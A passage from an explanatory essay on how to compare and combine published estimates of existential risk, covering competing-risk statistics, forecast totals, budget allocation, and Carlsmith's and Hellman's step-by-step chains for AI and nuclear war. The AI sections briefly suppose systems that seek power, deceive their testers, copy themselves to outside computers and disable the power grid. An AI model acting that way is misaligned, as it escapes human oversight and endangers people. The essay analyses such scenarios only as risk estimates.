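Whether a third or more of AI catastrophes would work through pathogens is a matter of judgement, and the answer could differ between extinction and smaller disasters. Someone who expects an AI system that escapes control to use a virus might put the share well above a third. AI's lead over pandemics in Ord's table would then depend on whether those catastrophes are counted as AI risk or pandemic risk. Someone who expects people to lose power gradually, without mass deaths, might put the share near zero, and AI would stay ahead either way.

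This judgement hardly matters when comparing AI with asteroids. AI has no obvious way to cause an asteroid impact, so the two risks share almost no disasters. Under any of the four rules, Ord's estimate for AI (1 in 10) stays far above his estimate for asteroids (1 in 1,000,000).

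## Add the risks without counting twice

Almost no disaster would involve both AI and an asteroid, but adding their probabilities still gives too high a total, because humanity can go extinct only once. If AI kills everyone in 2050, an asteroid that would otherwise have done so in 2090 can't cause a second extinction. The error is trivial for a risk as small as asteroids but not for large risks, where "the risk from A" could reasonably mean any of three different numbers.

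### Three numbers for one risk

Suppose that A and B would each have a 50% chance of causing extinction this century if the other didn't exist, and that these risks are independent. Humanity has a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of escaping both, so the total risk is 75%, not 100%. If A and B are equally likely to strike at any given time, each comes first in half of the extinctions, or 37.5% of all cases. Eliminating A would lower the total risk by 25 points, to 50%.

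Statisticians call this the problem of competing risks, which usually arises when they study causes of death in patients or laboratory animals. The *net* probability, 50% here, is the chance of dying from a cause if no other cause existed. The *crude* probability, 37.5%, is the chance of dying from that cause when the others are also present. The *removable* risk, 25 percentage points, is how much the total would fall if A disappeared.

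Only the crude probabilities add up to the total. The net probabilities add up to 100%, which is too high because they count twice the 25% of cases in which both disasters would have struck. The removable risks add up to 50%, which is too low because they leave those cases out. Eliminating A alone doesn't help in those cases, because B would have destroyed the world anyway.

The crude probability also depends on timing. If A can strike only before 2050 and B only afterwards, A causes extinction in 50% of cases and B in 25%. Removing either still lowers the total by 25 percentage points.

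Timing can reverse a ranking. If A has a net probability of 50%, all of it late in the century, and B has a net probability of 40%, all of it early, then B causes extinction in 40% of cases and A in only 30%. But removing A would lower the total by 30 points, while removing B would lower it by only 20. Net and removable risk, by contrast, always rank two risks in the same order, as long as removing one leaves the other's net probability unchanged. The gap between the two risks is then the same on both measures, because the cases in which both would strike count equally for each.

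The three numbers are close for most published figures, but not when someone thinks one risk is very high. Someone might put the net risk at 90% for AI and 20% for engineered pandemics. If the two are independent, the total is 92%, and eliminating pandemics would lower it by only two points. The crude risk from pandemics could be from 2% to 20%, depending on how likely the pandemic is to come before the AI catastrophe. This person could publish a crude 3% for pandemics while agreeing with a biologist who publishes a net 20%. Clancy roughly converted a crude probability to a net one by dividing the biosecurity specialists' 10.25% by 70%, to allow for worlds that AI had already transformed or that had already ended.

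### Why observation cannot settle how risks depend on each other

Everything so far assumed independence. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that researchers can't test that assumption from a record of deaths and their causes alone. He gave each cause a potential survival time, the age at which it would kill an animal if it were the only danger. The animal dies at the earliest of these ages, and an observer never learns the others. For any pattern of deaths the observer records, some set of independent survival times would produce the same pattern. Data that fit a model assuming independence therefore don't confirm the assumption, although Tsiatis noted that researchers often found a good fit reassuring.

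The error can be large. In one of his examples, an animal has a 37% chance of living to age 10 if only the first of two causes of death exists. Estimating that chance from the observed deaths, assuming the causes are independent, would give 14% even with no mistakes in the calculation.

Suppose someone could watch 1,000 copies of Earth for a century. A destroys 375, B destroys 375, and 250 survive. We would expect these results from the two independent 50% risks, but other explanations fit them equally well.

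| On a destroyed planet, would the other disaster have followed? | Net risk of each | Crude risk of each | Removable risk of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 75% | 37.5% | 0 points |
| In one case out of three (independence) | 50% | 37.5% | 25 points |
| Never | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5 points |

So even after observing a thousand planets, we couldn't tell whether eliminating A would save none of them or more than a third. More information about each planet might help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which measuring individuals' characteristics makes it possible to determine the dependence between risks, at least within two common families of statistical model. With many planets, we could compare those with large nuclear arsenals to those with small ones. But we have one planet and no extinctions, so any figure for the dependence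 has to come from reasoning about how the disasters would happen. Tsiatis similarly thought that progress in medicine required asking biological questions, such as whether heart disease makes people more likely to die of pneumonia.

For most technologies, the dependence is probably positive, meaning that a world in danger from one is more likely to be in danger from another. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, quotes Ord as expecting "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". A plausible reason is that governments that can't cooperate on one danger will probably fail to cooperate on others. Negative dependence is also possible, because a world government strong enough to prevent nuclear war might also be strong enough to become a permanent tyranny.

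A common cause of this kind can change the total only slightly. Suppose governments cooperate well in half of all possible worlds, where A and B each have a 2% risk, and badly in the other half, where each has an 18% risk. Each risk is 10% on average. If A and B are independent within each half, the total is 4.0% in the cooperative worlds and 32.8% in the others, which averages 18.4%. Two fully independent risks of 10% would give 19%. But making every world cooperative would cut the total from 18.4% to 4.0%, while eliminating either A or B would cut it only to 10%.

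### Bounds on the total

Without knowing the dependence, a reader can still put limits on the total. It is lowest under full overlap, when the smaller disasters would strike only in worlds that the largest would also have destroyed. The total then equals the largest single risk. It is highest under mutual exclusion, when no world faces more than one disaster, and the total is then the sum. Under independence, the total is

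P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The table applies these rules to two equal risks.

| Each risk alone | Full overlap | Independence | Mutual exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.99% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

When the risks are small, treating them as independent gives almost the same total as treating them as mutually exclusive. If the probabilities add up to *S*, the two totals differ by at most *S*²/2, which is half a percentage point when *S* is 10%.

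Full overlap can matter even for small risks. Ten risks of 1% each give a total of 10% under mutual exclusion, 9.6% under independence, and 1% under full overlap. But if one risk makes up at least half of the sum, full overlap reduces the total by at most half.

According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord recommends a similar test for setting priorities, which is to see what changes if the risks are independent, fully correlated or fully anti-correlated. With the figures in his table, eliminating AI risk would lower the total by 9.1 percentage points if the risks are independent, 6.7 if they are fully correlated and 10 if they are fully anti-correlated. Eliminating engineered pandemics would lower it by 2.8, 0 and 3.3 points respectively. AI remains the higher priority in all three cases, but the value of eliminating engineered pandemics ranges from nothing to their whole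 estimated risk. *A critique of The Precipice*, a forum post that disputes much else in the chapter, calls Ord's mathematical treatment of combined risks "very solid".

### Checking published totals

Excluding the two subtotals, the rows in Ord's table add up to 19.0%. If the risks are independent, their combined probability is 17.8%. Ord's stated total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. The difference may only reflect rounding, since 17.8% is 1 in 5.6, so the lower total doesn't show that he allowed for positive correlation.

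Ord's factor-of-three uncertainty about each row affects the total far more than the dependence between rows does. If the rows are treated as independent, lowering the AI estimate alone from 10% to 3.3% gives a total of 12%, and raising it to 30% gives 36%.

Ord also guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. A tenth of his total estimate of 1 in 6 is about 1.7 percentage points, well above his 0.1% for nuclear war. Like the effect of any risk factor, this amount is already included in the other rows.

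#### Metaculus

In *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, Tamay combined an earlier set of Metaculus forecasts, which implied about an 18% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity this century. Tamay's figures for near extinction, a loss of at least 95%, add up to 3.67%. If the causes are independent, the combined risk is 3.64%. Whether or not they are independent, the combined risk can't be lower than the 2.6% for AI alone, so adding the figures overstates it by at most about one percentage point.

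For given individual risks, positive correlation means more overlap between catastrophes, which pushes the total below 3.64%. Tamay mistakenly reasons in the opposite direction, guessing that 3.67% is closer to the truth than 3.64% because catastrophes are probably positively correlated. Another argument for adding the risks is that the Metaculus questions attribute each catastrophe to one principal cause. The forecasts are therefore closer to crude probabilities than to net ones, and crude probabilities add up exactly.

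The lower limit reveals an error in another forum post. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives Metaculus figures from September 2023 and states that, if the risks are independent, they imply a 1.9% chance of near extinction by 2100. But its table lists 3.39% for AI alone, and no total can be smaller than its largest part. Under independence, the rows give 3.65%. The 1.9% fits the June 2022 figures, so the author seems to have updated the rows but not the total. The post's total of 17% for smaller catastrophes doesn't match either set of figures. The 2023 rows give about 12% under independence.

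A commenter on that post asked whether a stated total equal to the sum of its parts would leave any room for unknown dangers. It can, because different people forecast each question. Another commenter pointed out that two global catastrophes could happen in the same century, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. The individual rows would count both, but the total counts a century with at least one catastrophe only once. If the rows overlap this way and still add up to the stated total, some of that total must come from something else.

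#### The superforecasters' missing half

The superforecasters' median extinction forecasts for 2100, which Hadshar lists by risk source, add up to 0.47%, of which AI accounts for 0.38%. When the tournament asked separately about extinction from all causes, their median was 1%. Overlap between risks can't explain this difference, because it would make the total lower than the sum of its parts.

Part of the gap could come from risks that Hadshar's table doesn't list. It has no rows for climate change, nanotechnology or dangers that nobody has thought of, whereas Ord's table has rows for unforeseen and other risks. But an "other" category would have to be 0.53% to fill the whole gap, which would mean that superforecasters consider the unlisted dangers more likely than AI to cause extinction.

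The gap is proportionally larger for 2050. The superforecasters gave a total of 0.3%, but their figures for AI, nuclear weapons and natural hazards other than pathogens add up to only 0.041%. The tournament has no pathogen forecasts for 2050, but even adding the pathogen figures for the whole period to 2100 raises the sum only to 0.053%. For the loss of a tenth of humanity by 2100, the individual risks add up to 7.98%, close to the stated total of 9.05%.

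Medians could also produce such a gap, even if the list were complete. Suppose that three forecasters each worry about a different danger:

| Forecaster (invented figures) | AI | Nuclear war | Pathogens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Second | 0.05% | 0.9% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Third | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Median | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1% |

The medians for the three dangers add up to 0.15%, although all three forecasters put the total at 1%. Each column's median is unaffected by the high figure from the one person who is worried about that danger. The effect would disappear if the same people gave the highest figures for everything, because the medians would then all come from one forecaster and add up exactly. The tournament's participants did tend to be high or low across all the risks, so the effect was probably weaker than in this example.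 We would need each forecaster's own answers to find out how much of the 0.53% it explains. Some forecasters may also have chosen 1% because it is a round number.

The 2008 Oxford survey has a gap in the same direction. Its rows, which *Global catastrophic risk* reproduces, add up to 17.6%, or 16.6% if "all wars" already includes nuclear war, but the stated total is 19%. Such gaps are a little surprising, because estimating dangers one at a time tends to produce too high a sum. In either case, dividing a row by the stated total would not give a reliable share. For example, the superforecasters' figure for AI is 38% of their total for extinction but 81% of the sum of the rows.

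### Dividing a budget between risks

Removable risk is the right measure for deciding where to spend money. Ord measures a risk's importance in nearly the same way, by its contribution to total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes his rule that the ideal global budget is proportional to those contributions when the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. The post objects that Ord doesn't justify the rule and that it appears only as a conjecture in the article he seems to have taken it from. It also argues that the risks are unlikely to be equally tractable. For example, biologists understand the danger from pathogens fairly well, while nobody yet knows exactly how AI could go wrong.

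Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, derived an exact rule for a simpler case and tested whether people follow it. The goal is to survive several independent risks, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Spending on a risk raises the chance of surviving it in proportion to the money spent. Let *s* be the current chance of surviving a risk, and *a* the increase that the whole budget would buy. The best plan is to spend first on the risk with the lowest *s*/*a*, a ratio that Elga and colleagues call "complacency". Once that ratio reaches the next lowest, the money is split between the two risks so that their ratios rise together, and so on until it runs out.

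Suppose that the chances of surviving A and B are 40% and 60%, and that a budget of $100 million could add 30 percentage points to either. The rule gives about $83 million to A and $17 million to B, which brings both chances to 65% and the chance of surviving both to 0.65 × 0.65, or 42.3%. An even split gives 0.55 × 0.75, or 41.3%. Spending everything on A gives 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

When a dollar buys the same number of points of protection against either risk, the more dangerous risk deserves more money, because an extra point of protection against A helps only if humanity also survives B. Each point of protection against A therefore counts at 60% of its value, and each point against B at 40%. This effect can outweigh a large difference in how many points the money buys. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better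 than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

In the experiments, 2,072 Americans recruited online acted as directors of an organisation with a hypothetical $100 million to divide among efforts to prevent three independent disasters. Participants saw each disaster's probability and how far spending the whole budget on it could reduce that probability. Each person answered six of 120 different problems.

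People spread the money more evenly than the rule recommends. They gave more to risks that money could reduce further, roughly as they should, but responded much too weakly to how dangerous each risk already was. Elga and colleagues fitted a formula with one weight for the chance of survival and another for the effect of spending. These weights were 3.63 and 2.98 for the best plans, but 0.97 and 2.39 for people's choices in the first experiment.

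A second experiment described the same problems in terms of survival, in case the wording was to blame. One group also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply the chance of surviving each disaster, which nearly gives away the answer. Neither version improved the choices, and 59% of those who saw the factors failed an attention check, compared with about a third of the others. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, so that nobody has to combine the individual risks mentally.

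The participants were members of the public, not policymakers. In practice, each extra dollar usually buys less than the one before. The problems used far higher risks than most published estimates, with some survival chances of only a few percent. If the only risks were AI at 10% and engineered pandemics at 3.3%, and they were independent, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point would raise overall survival by 0.97 points, and cutting the pandemic risk by the same amount would raise it by 0.9. That 7% difference is negligible compared with the uncertainty about what the money could achieve.

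If someone puts AI risk at 90%, cutting pandemic risk by one percentage point raises their estimate of overall survival by only 0.1 points, while cutting AI risk by one point raises it almost ten times as much. This calculation counts only whether humanity survives all the risks. It leaves out the people whom pandemic prevention would keep alive before an AI catastrophe, and the smaller pandemics that prevention would also stop.

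## Allow for routes to disaster that no one has mapped

One technology can cause the same disaster in many ways, so even a single row in a table of risks combines several routes. One forecaster might list the routes they can think of, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. Another might judge the risk as a whole and allow for routes that no one has thought of. Their figures aren't comparable, even for the same outcome and period, because the first excludes any route the forecaster didn't think of.

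In an invented example, technologies A and B each carry a true risk of 6%, spread evenly over six routes. Researchers know only two of A's routes, so a forecaster who adds up the known routes publishes 2%. Another forecaster judges B as a whole and publishes 6%, which makes B look three times as dangerous as A. A similar error can occur when both forecasters add up known routes. The technology with fewer known routes looks safer, but it may have fewer only because it is new or little studied.

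The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates this with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatalities before its crash in July 2000. A tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire and brought the plane down. Engineers could have estimated the probability of this chain in advance, because Concorde's tyres failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a tank. But that estimate would have covered only one way to crash. It would not have included wing failure, for example, and the day before the accident Air France had found cracks in the wings of four of its six Concordes.

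The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 could have led to nuclear war by routes that nobody in Washington knew about. American destroyers forced Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. According to one crew member, a captain ordered his men to arm theirs before another officer calmed him down. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured invading Cuba, unaware that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons. Americans learned of those weapons in 1992 and of the torpedo incident only in 2002.

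### Six steps to losing control of AI

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the risk from AI along one main route. That route involves systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking, research or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The table calls them "advanced systems". Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

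| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
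| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the third step only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless a system deceives its testers. He also gives the fifth step 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the defeat of humanity.

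Carlsmith treats the 5% as a lower bound, because AI systems could take power without all six steps holding. People might build advanced systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, and less sophisticated systems might also seek power. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for such cases. This implies that his six steps cover between 70% and 85% of the risk from power-seeking AI.

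The extra points still don't cover every kind of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith excludes cases in which AI gives the wrong people power, such as terrorists with an AI-designed virus, and cases in which misaligned systems cause ruin without seeking power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another route that fits the chain poorly, in which many smaller harms from AI compound and cascade over time into an existential catastrophe without any single powerful system having to take over.

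In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying which steps had changed. Modest increases could account for the doubling, since raising the first five probabilities by about a seventh each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, brings the product to 10.4%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

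### From a nuclear war to the last survivors

Hellman's chain for nuclear war stops much earlier than Carlsmith's. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), an article about his analysis, he estimated a 6% chance each year of an event that could set off a major crisis, and a 33% chance that such an event would do so. Together these give about a 2% chance of a major crisis each year. He put the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10–50%, so the annual probability of nuclear use is between 0.2% and 1%.

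The remaining step leads from the first weapon to a full-scale war. Hellman compared the danger to living among at least 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a 0.0001% annual chance of catastrophic failure. That is a risk of 0.02–0.5% a year, which implies that he also gave this last step a probability of 10–50%. He called the result a lower bound because it covered only one way for deterrence to fail and excluded others, such as nuclear terrorism.

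Hellman later explained that he had also chosen cautious numbers in 2008 to avoid seeming alarmist. By 2021 he preferred to estimate the rate of major crises directly, since fewer steps leave less room for error. He put the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year. He argued that 10% would be too high because the world would then have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving its 66 years of deterrence so far. He thought 0.1% was too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years, and through perhaps fifteen crises like the Cuban one, before a nuclear war became a serious prospect. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the danger before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to one round of Russian roulette every fifteen years, and the danger since then to one round a year.

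Hellman's estimate for nuclear war covers only the start of a disaster, so it can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5% chance of a permanent loss from AI. At Hellman's 1% a year, the chance of a major nuclear war between 2021 and 2070 is 39%, nearly eight times Carlsmith's figure. To compare the two risks, a reader has to estimate how likely such a war is to lead, through famine and the collapse of societies, to the death of the last survivors.

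The most studied link is nuclear winter, in which soot would block sunlight for years and cause crops to fail. One of the two rival models in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review gives over five billion deaths after a war between Russia and the United States, and more than two billion after a war between India and Pakistan. The other model gives a different death toll, but even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive, so extinction would require something more than the modelled famine.

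The survivors would include people far from the war, and humanity would go extinct only if nearly all the survivors died or became too few to feed themselves and have children. The evidence on whether that would happen is indirect. Scientists once thought that the Toba eruption, which would also have dimmed the sun, had nearly wiped out humanity, but more recent evidence suggests that it didn't. Some researchers think that a few human populations would survive even an asteroid like the one that hit when the dinosaurs died out, while Ord considers extinction quite likely in that case. These comparisons favour survival after a nuclear winter, but only weakly, because Toba's survivors already lived without farms, fuel or trade, whereas most people today would have to learn how.

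Suppose, for illustration, that half of all major nuclear wars cause a severe winter, that a fifth of those winters cause societies to collapse everywhere, and that 1% of those collapses end in extinction. The 39% chance of war then becomes a 0.04% chance of extinction. If another 9% of the collapses are permanent but leave some people alive, the chance of existential catastrophe is about 0.4%. The step from collapse to extinction has the weakest evidence, but it affects the result as much as any other. Raising its probability from 1% to 10% makes extinction ten times as likely.

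This longer chain still covers only one route to disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats, so survivors of the famine might die in a pandemic that people today could contain.

### Why chains come out low and stories come out high

A long chain can also understate a risk because the estimates for its steps are biased. One bias Carlsmith mentions is that people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds companies and governments are careless, and each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, while in the other half they are careful and each step has a 10% chance. Each step then averages 50%, and multiplying the five averages gives 3%. The real probability is about 30%, because a careless world is likely to go through all five steps.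 Someone who took the first step as given would realise that they were probably in a careless world and raise their estimate for the second step to 82%.

Carlsmith also worries that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each additional step lowers the final estimate. Ten independent steps that are each 99% likely have a 90% chance of all happening. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step would get at most 35%.

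To check for these biases, Carlsmith condensed his argument into three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also reversed the steps to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95%. He doubted that these checks helped much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make the versions consistent.

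Using fewer steps can cause the opposite error, because it hides how many things have to go wrong. Adding details to a story often makes it more convincing, but each detail is one more thing that has to happen. In one such story, an AI system deceives its testers, copies itself to outside computers, recruits human helpers and disables the power grid. If each event has a 60% chance given those before it, the whole story has about a 13% chance. A listener who finds every part more likely than not could easily guess a much higher number.

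Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own argument, which he calls "a very specific way things could go". He suspects that visions of the future like this are generally wrong, often for reasons their authors never considered. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, but only roughly.

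The two errors can reinforce each other in a comparison. If someone estimates the risk from AI using a vivid story and the risk from nuclear war using a single long chain of events, the AI figure will tend to be too high and the nuclear figure too low. Splitting the AI story into steps and adding other routes to nuclear war would make the comparison fairer.

### Origin, spread and the final step

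Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide the path to extinction into three stages: the origin of a disaster, its spread to a global scale, and the final step in which it reaches everyone. Beard and colleagues similarly describe global catastrophes as a triggering event, a systemic collapse that spreads the damage, and a failure to limit it. Sorting estimates by stage shows where evidence is lacking, which for most technologies is the final stage.

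Astronomers know unusually well how likely a large asteroid is to hit Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and puts the chance of one that size hitting Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Researchers know far less about whether the impact would cause civilisation to collapse. Similarly, climate scientists track emissions and warming closely but, according to Kemp and colleagues, have left the worst outcomes "dangerously unexplored". For nuclear war, researchers have detailed histories of near misses and competing models of the soot it would produce, but hardly any evidence of how often a collapse would end in extinction.

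For engineered pathogens, too, the step from collapse to extinction is weakly supported. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from work by Gopal and colleagues. In the "wildfire" scenario, outbreaks disrupt food, water, power and policing. In the "stealth" scenario, a disease with a long incubation period infects most people before anyone notices symptoms. Both end in the collapse of civilisation, so a forecaster would still have to estimate how likely extinction is after that. History suggests that the gap is wide. By one estimate, diseases brought by European colonists killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, yet the survivors have living descendants. An attacker who kept releasing new pathogens could make extinction more likely than that precedent suggests.

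Four of Carlsmith's six steps cover the origin of an AI disaster, from the first advanced systems to a trillion dollars of damage. He then gives a single probability, 40%, for everything from that damage to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The spread of the disaster is therefore the least developed part of his estimate for disempowerment. An estimate for extinction would need a further step to show why AI systems that had taken power would leave nobody alive. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the spread of an AI disaster from failed attempts to stop it and failed recovery, but they give no probabilities for these stages.

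The most uncertain stage limits the precision of the whole estimate. If a forecaster knows the chance that a disaster starts to within a factor of two, but the chance of the final step only to within a factor of a hundred, more research on how the disaster starts will do little to narrow the estimate for extinction.

### Do separate hazards make sense?

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to studying one hazard at a time and asking whether it could kill everyone. They argue that disasters result from how hazards interact with the societies they strike. A hazard does more damage if people are in its way (exposure), if the systems they depend on are fragile (vulnerability), and if attempts to deal with it fail or backfire (response). One failure can then set off others. For example, an eruption far smaller than the Toba supereruption could be catastrophic if it hit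 critical infrastructure, but a list of extinction threats would include only the supervolcano.

They give another example, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying doesn't look like a global threat by itself, but if a nuclear war or a large eruption stopped it for a long time, the warming it had held back would arrive quickly. With invented numbers, a limited nuclear war might have a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe in a world without spraying and a 30% chance in a world that relies on it. Anyone estimating the risk from a limited nuclear war therefore has to say which world they mean.

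Cremer and Kemp also think that looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone favours speculative dangers. They believe researchers rank AI above climate change partly because they can tell a more complete story about AI killing everyone, and nobody can yet rule that story out. There is much more data on climate change, which limits what writers can claim about it. This is a serious criticism of rankings that rest on stories, but it doesn't show that the AI estimates are too high, since a risk with little data behind it could be large or small.

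Beard and colleagues had given the main argument for separate figures a year earlier. Governments and funders have to choose which risks to work on first, and whether to accept more of one risk to reduce another, as when research could lead to either vaccines or weapons. To decide, they need some estimate of how large each risk is. Beard and colleagues don't treat hazards as isolated either, and want an overall assessment that includes the resilience of global systems.

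Cremer and Kemp say they want research on hazards to continue. Instead of asking whether something is an existential risk, they would ask how much a process or event raises the overall probability of extinction, given the state of the world. Answering that question still produces a figure for each process, close to the removable risk from the previous section but with the state of the world specified. Their objection therefore rules out figures meant to hold in any state of the world, but not every ranking of risks.

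It also identifies protections against several risks at once, which a ranking of technologies would miss. A food supply that could withstand several dark years would help people survive a nuclear winter, a huge eruption or an asteroid impact. If it halved the probability of the final step for all three, no single row of the ranking would show its full benefit.

### Leaving room for surprises

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen anthropogenic risks covers only dangers that aren't listed elsewhere in his table. An unforeseen way for a known technology to cause a disaster belongs in that technology's row.

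Biology has already produced one such surprise. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They warned that such bacteria could probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Two forecasters who agree about this risk may still need to revise their totals by different amounts. One who had listed only modified versions of existing germs should add the whole risk, while one who had judged pathogens as a whole should add less, because that estimate already left some room for such discoveries.

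No formula gives the right margin for missing routes, but a reader can often tell whether it could change a ranking. If the estimate built from listed routes is the larger of the two, adding the missing routes only increases its lead. If it is the smaller, the ranking depends on how much the missing routes would add. If a list gives 2% for one technology and an overall judgement gives 6% for another, the missing routes would have to add more than four percentage points to reverse the ranking, which is more than twice the total for the listed routes. That is hard to believe for a hazard people have studied for decades, but much less so for a technology only a few years old.

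In the earlier comparison of Carlsmith's 5% for AI with Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war, only the AI figure comes from listed steps. Counting missing routes would only raise that figure, so they can't reverse the order, but overestimated probabilities for the steps could. Even the bottom of Carlsmith's range, about 1%, is ten times Ord's nuclear estimate, and it would still be about three times as high if Ord's figure were tripled.

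## Judge how each probability was produced

Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids over the next century at 1 in 1,000,000 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10. Astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids that could hit Earth, but there has been no civilisation-destroying AI catastrophe to observe. A calculation mistake could make the asteroid figure badly wrong, and one person's bias could do the same to the AI figure. These errors differ in size and often in direction, so a reader needs to know how each figure was produced before trusting the ratio between them.

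### Counts, models and judgements

The most solid probabilities come from counting past events, such as impacts and eruptions, and dividing by the time over which they happened, but somebody still has to interpret the record. Beard and colleagues note that researchers on existential risk widely cite one estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although it is higher than most others and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. They also quote a scientist named Love, who compared his estimate for an extreme solar storm with a colleague's and could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

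Pandemics and wars that could threaten civilisation are too rare to count, so researchers often extrapolate from smaller ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tries this with a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending the pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years, though titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The observed pattern covers about three tenfold increases in deaths, and the extrapolation adds another seven. If each of those seven increases made attacks rarer by twice the assumed factor, the estimate would be 2^7, or 128, times too high.

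Another approach is to multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster. Lipsitch and Inglesby used it to estimate the chance that experiments on influenza viruses would cause a pandemic, and so did Fouchier. According to Beard and colleagues, they all used the same simple model, which combines the probability of a laboratory-acquired infection with the probability of a biosecurity failure. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million. They disagreed partly about how to use old accident records, because Fouchier argued that safety standards had generally risen. A reader who saw only one of the estimates, with its formula and data, could easily take it for an objective measurement.

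For AI, researchers have had to rely on judgement. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source that discussed the threat from AI. Carlsmith later broke his estimate into six steps, but the probability of each step is still his own judgement.

The table gives Beard and colleagues' ratings of the methods. "Accessibility" is how easily a small research group could use each one.

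| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
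| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Opinions weighted by track record or reputation | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The doomsday argument uses our position in human history to infer how long humanity will last. Different versions have given a 20% chance of extinction within a century and a less than 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years. Even if they agreed, the argument couldn't rank two technologies, because it names no cause. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster through the combinations of failures that could produce it, and a Bayesian network also represents how those failures depend on each other. In a structured discussion such as the Delphi technique, experts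 give anonymous estimates with reasons, read a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own.

Simple extrapolation scores lower for rigour than an opinion survey. The ratings are informal, but they contradict the common assumption that a figure calculated from data always deserves more trust than an opinion. The most rigorous method, adapting a large model of climate or disease, is also the hardest for a small group to use, and most such models weren't designed for catastrophes. The easiest methods score lowest for rigour, which helps explain why weak estimates are so common.

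### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

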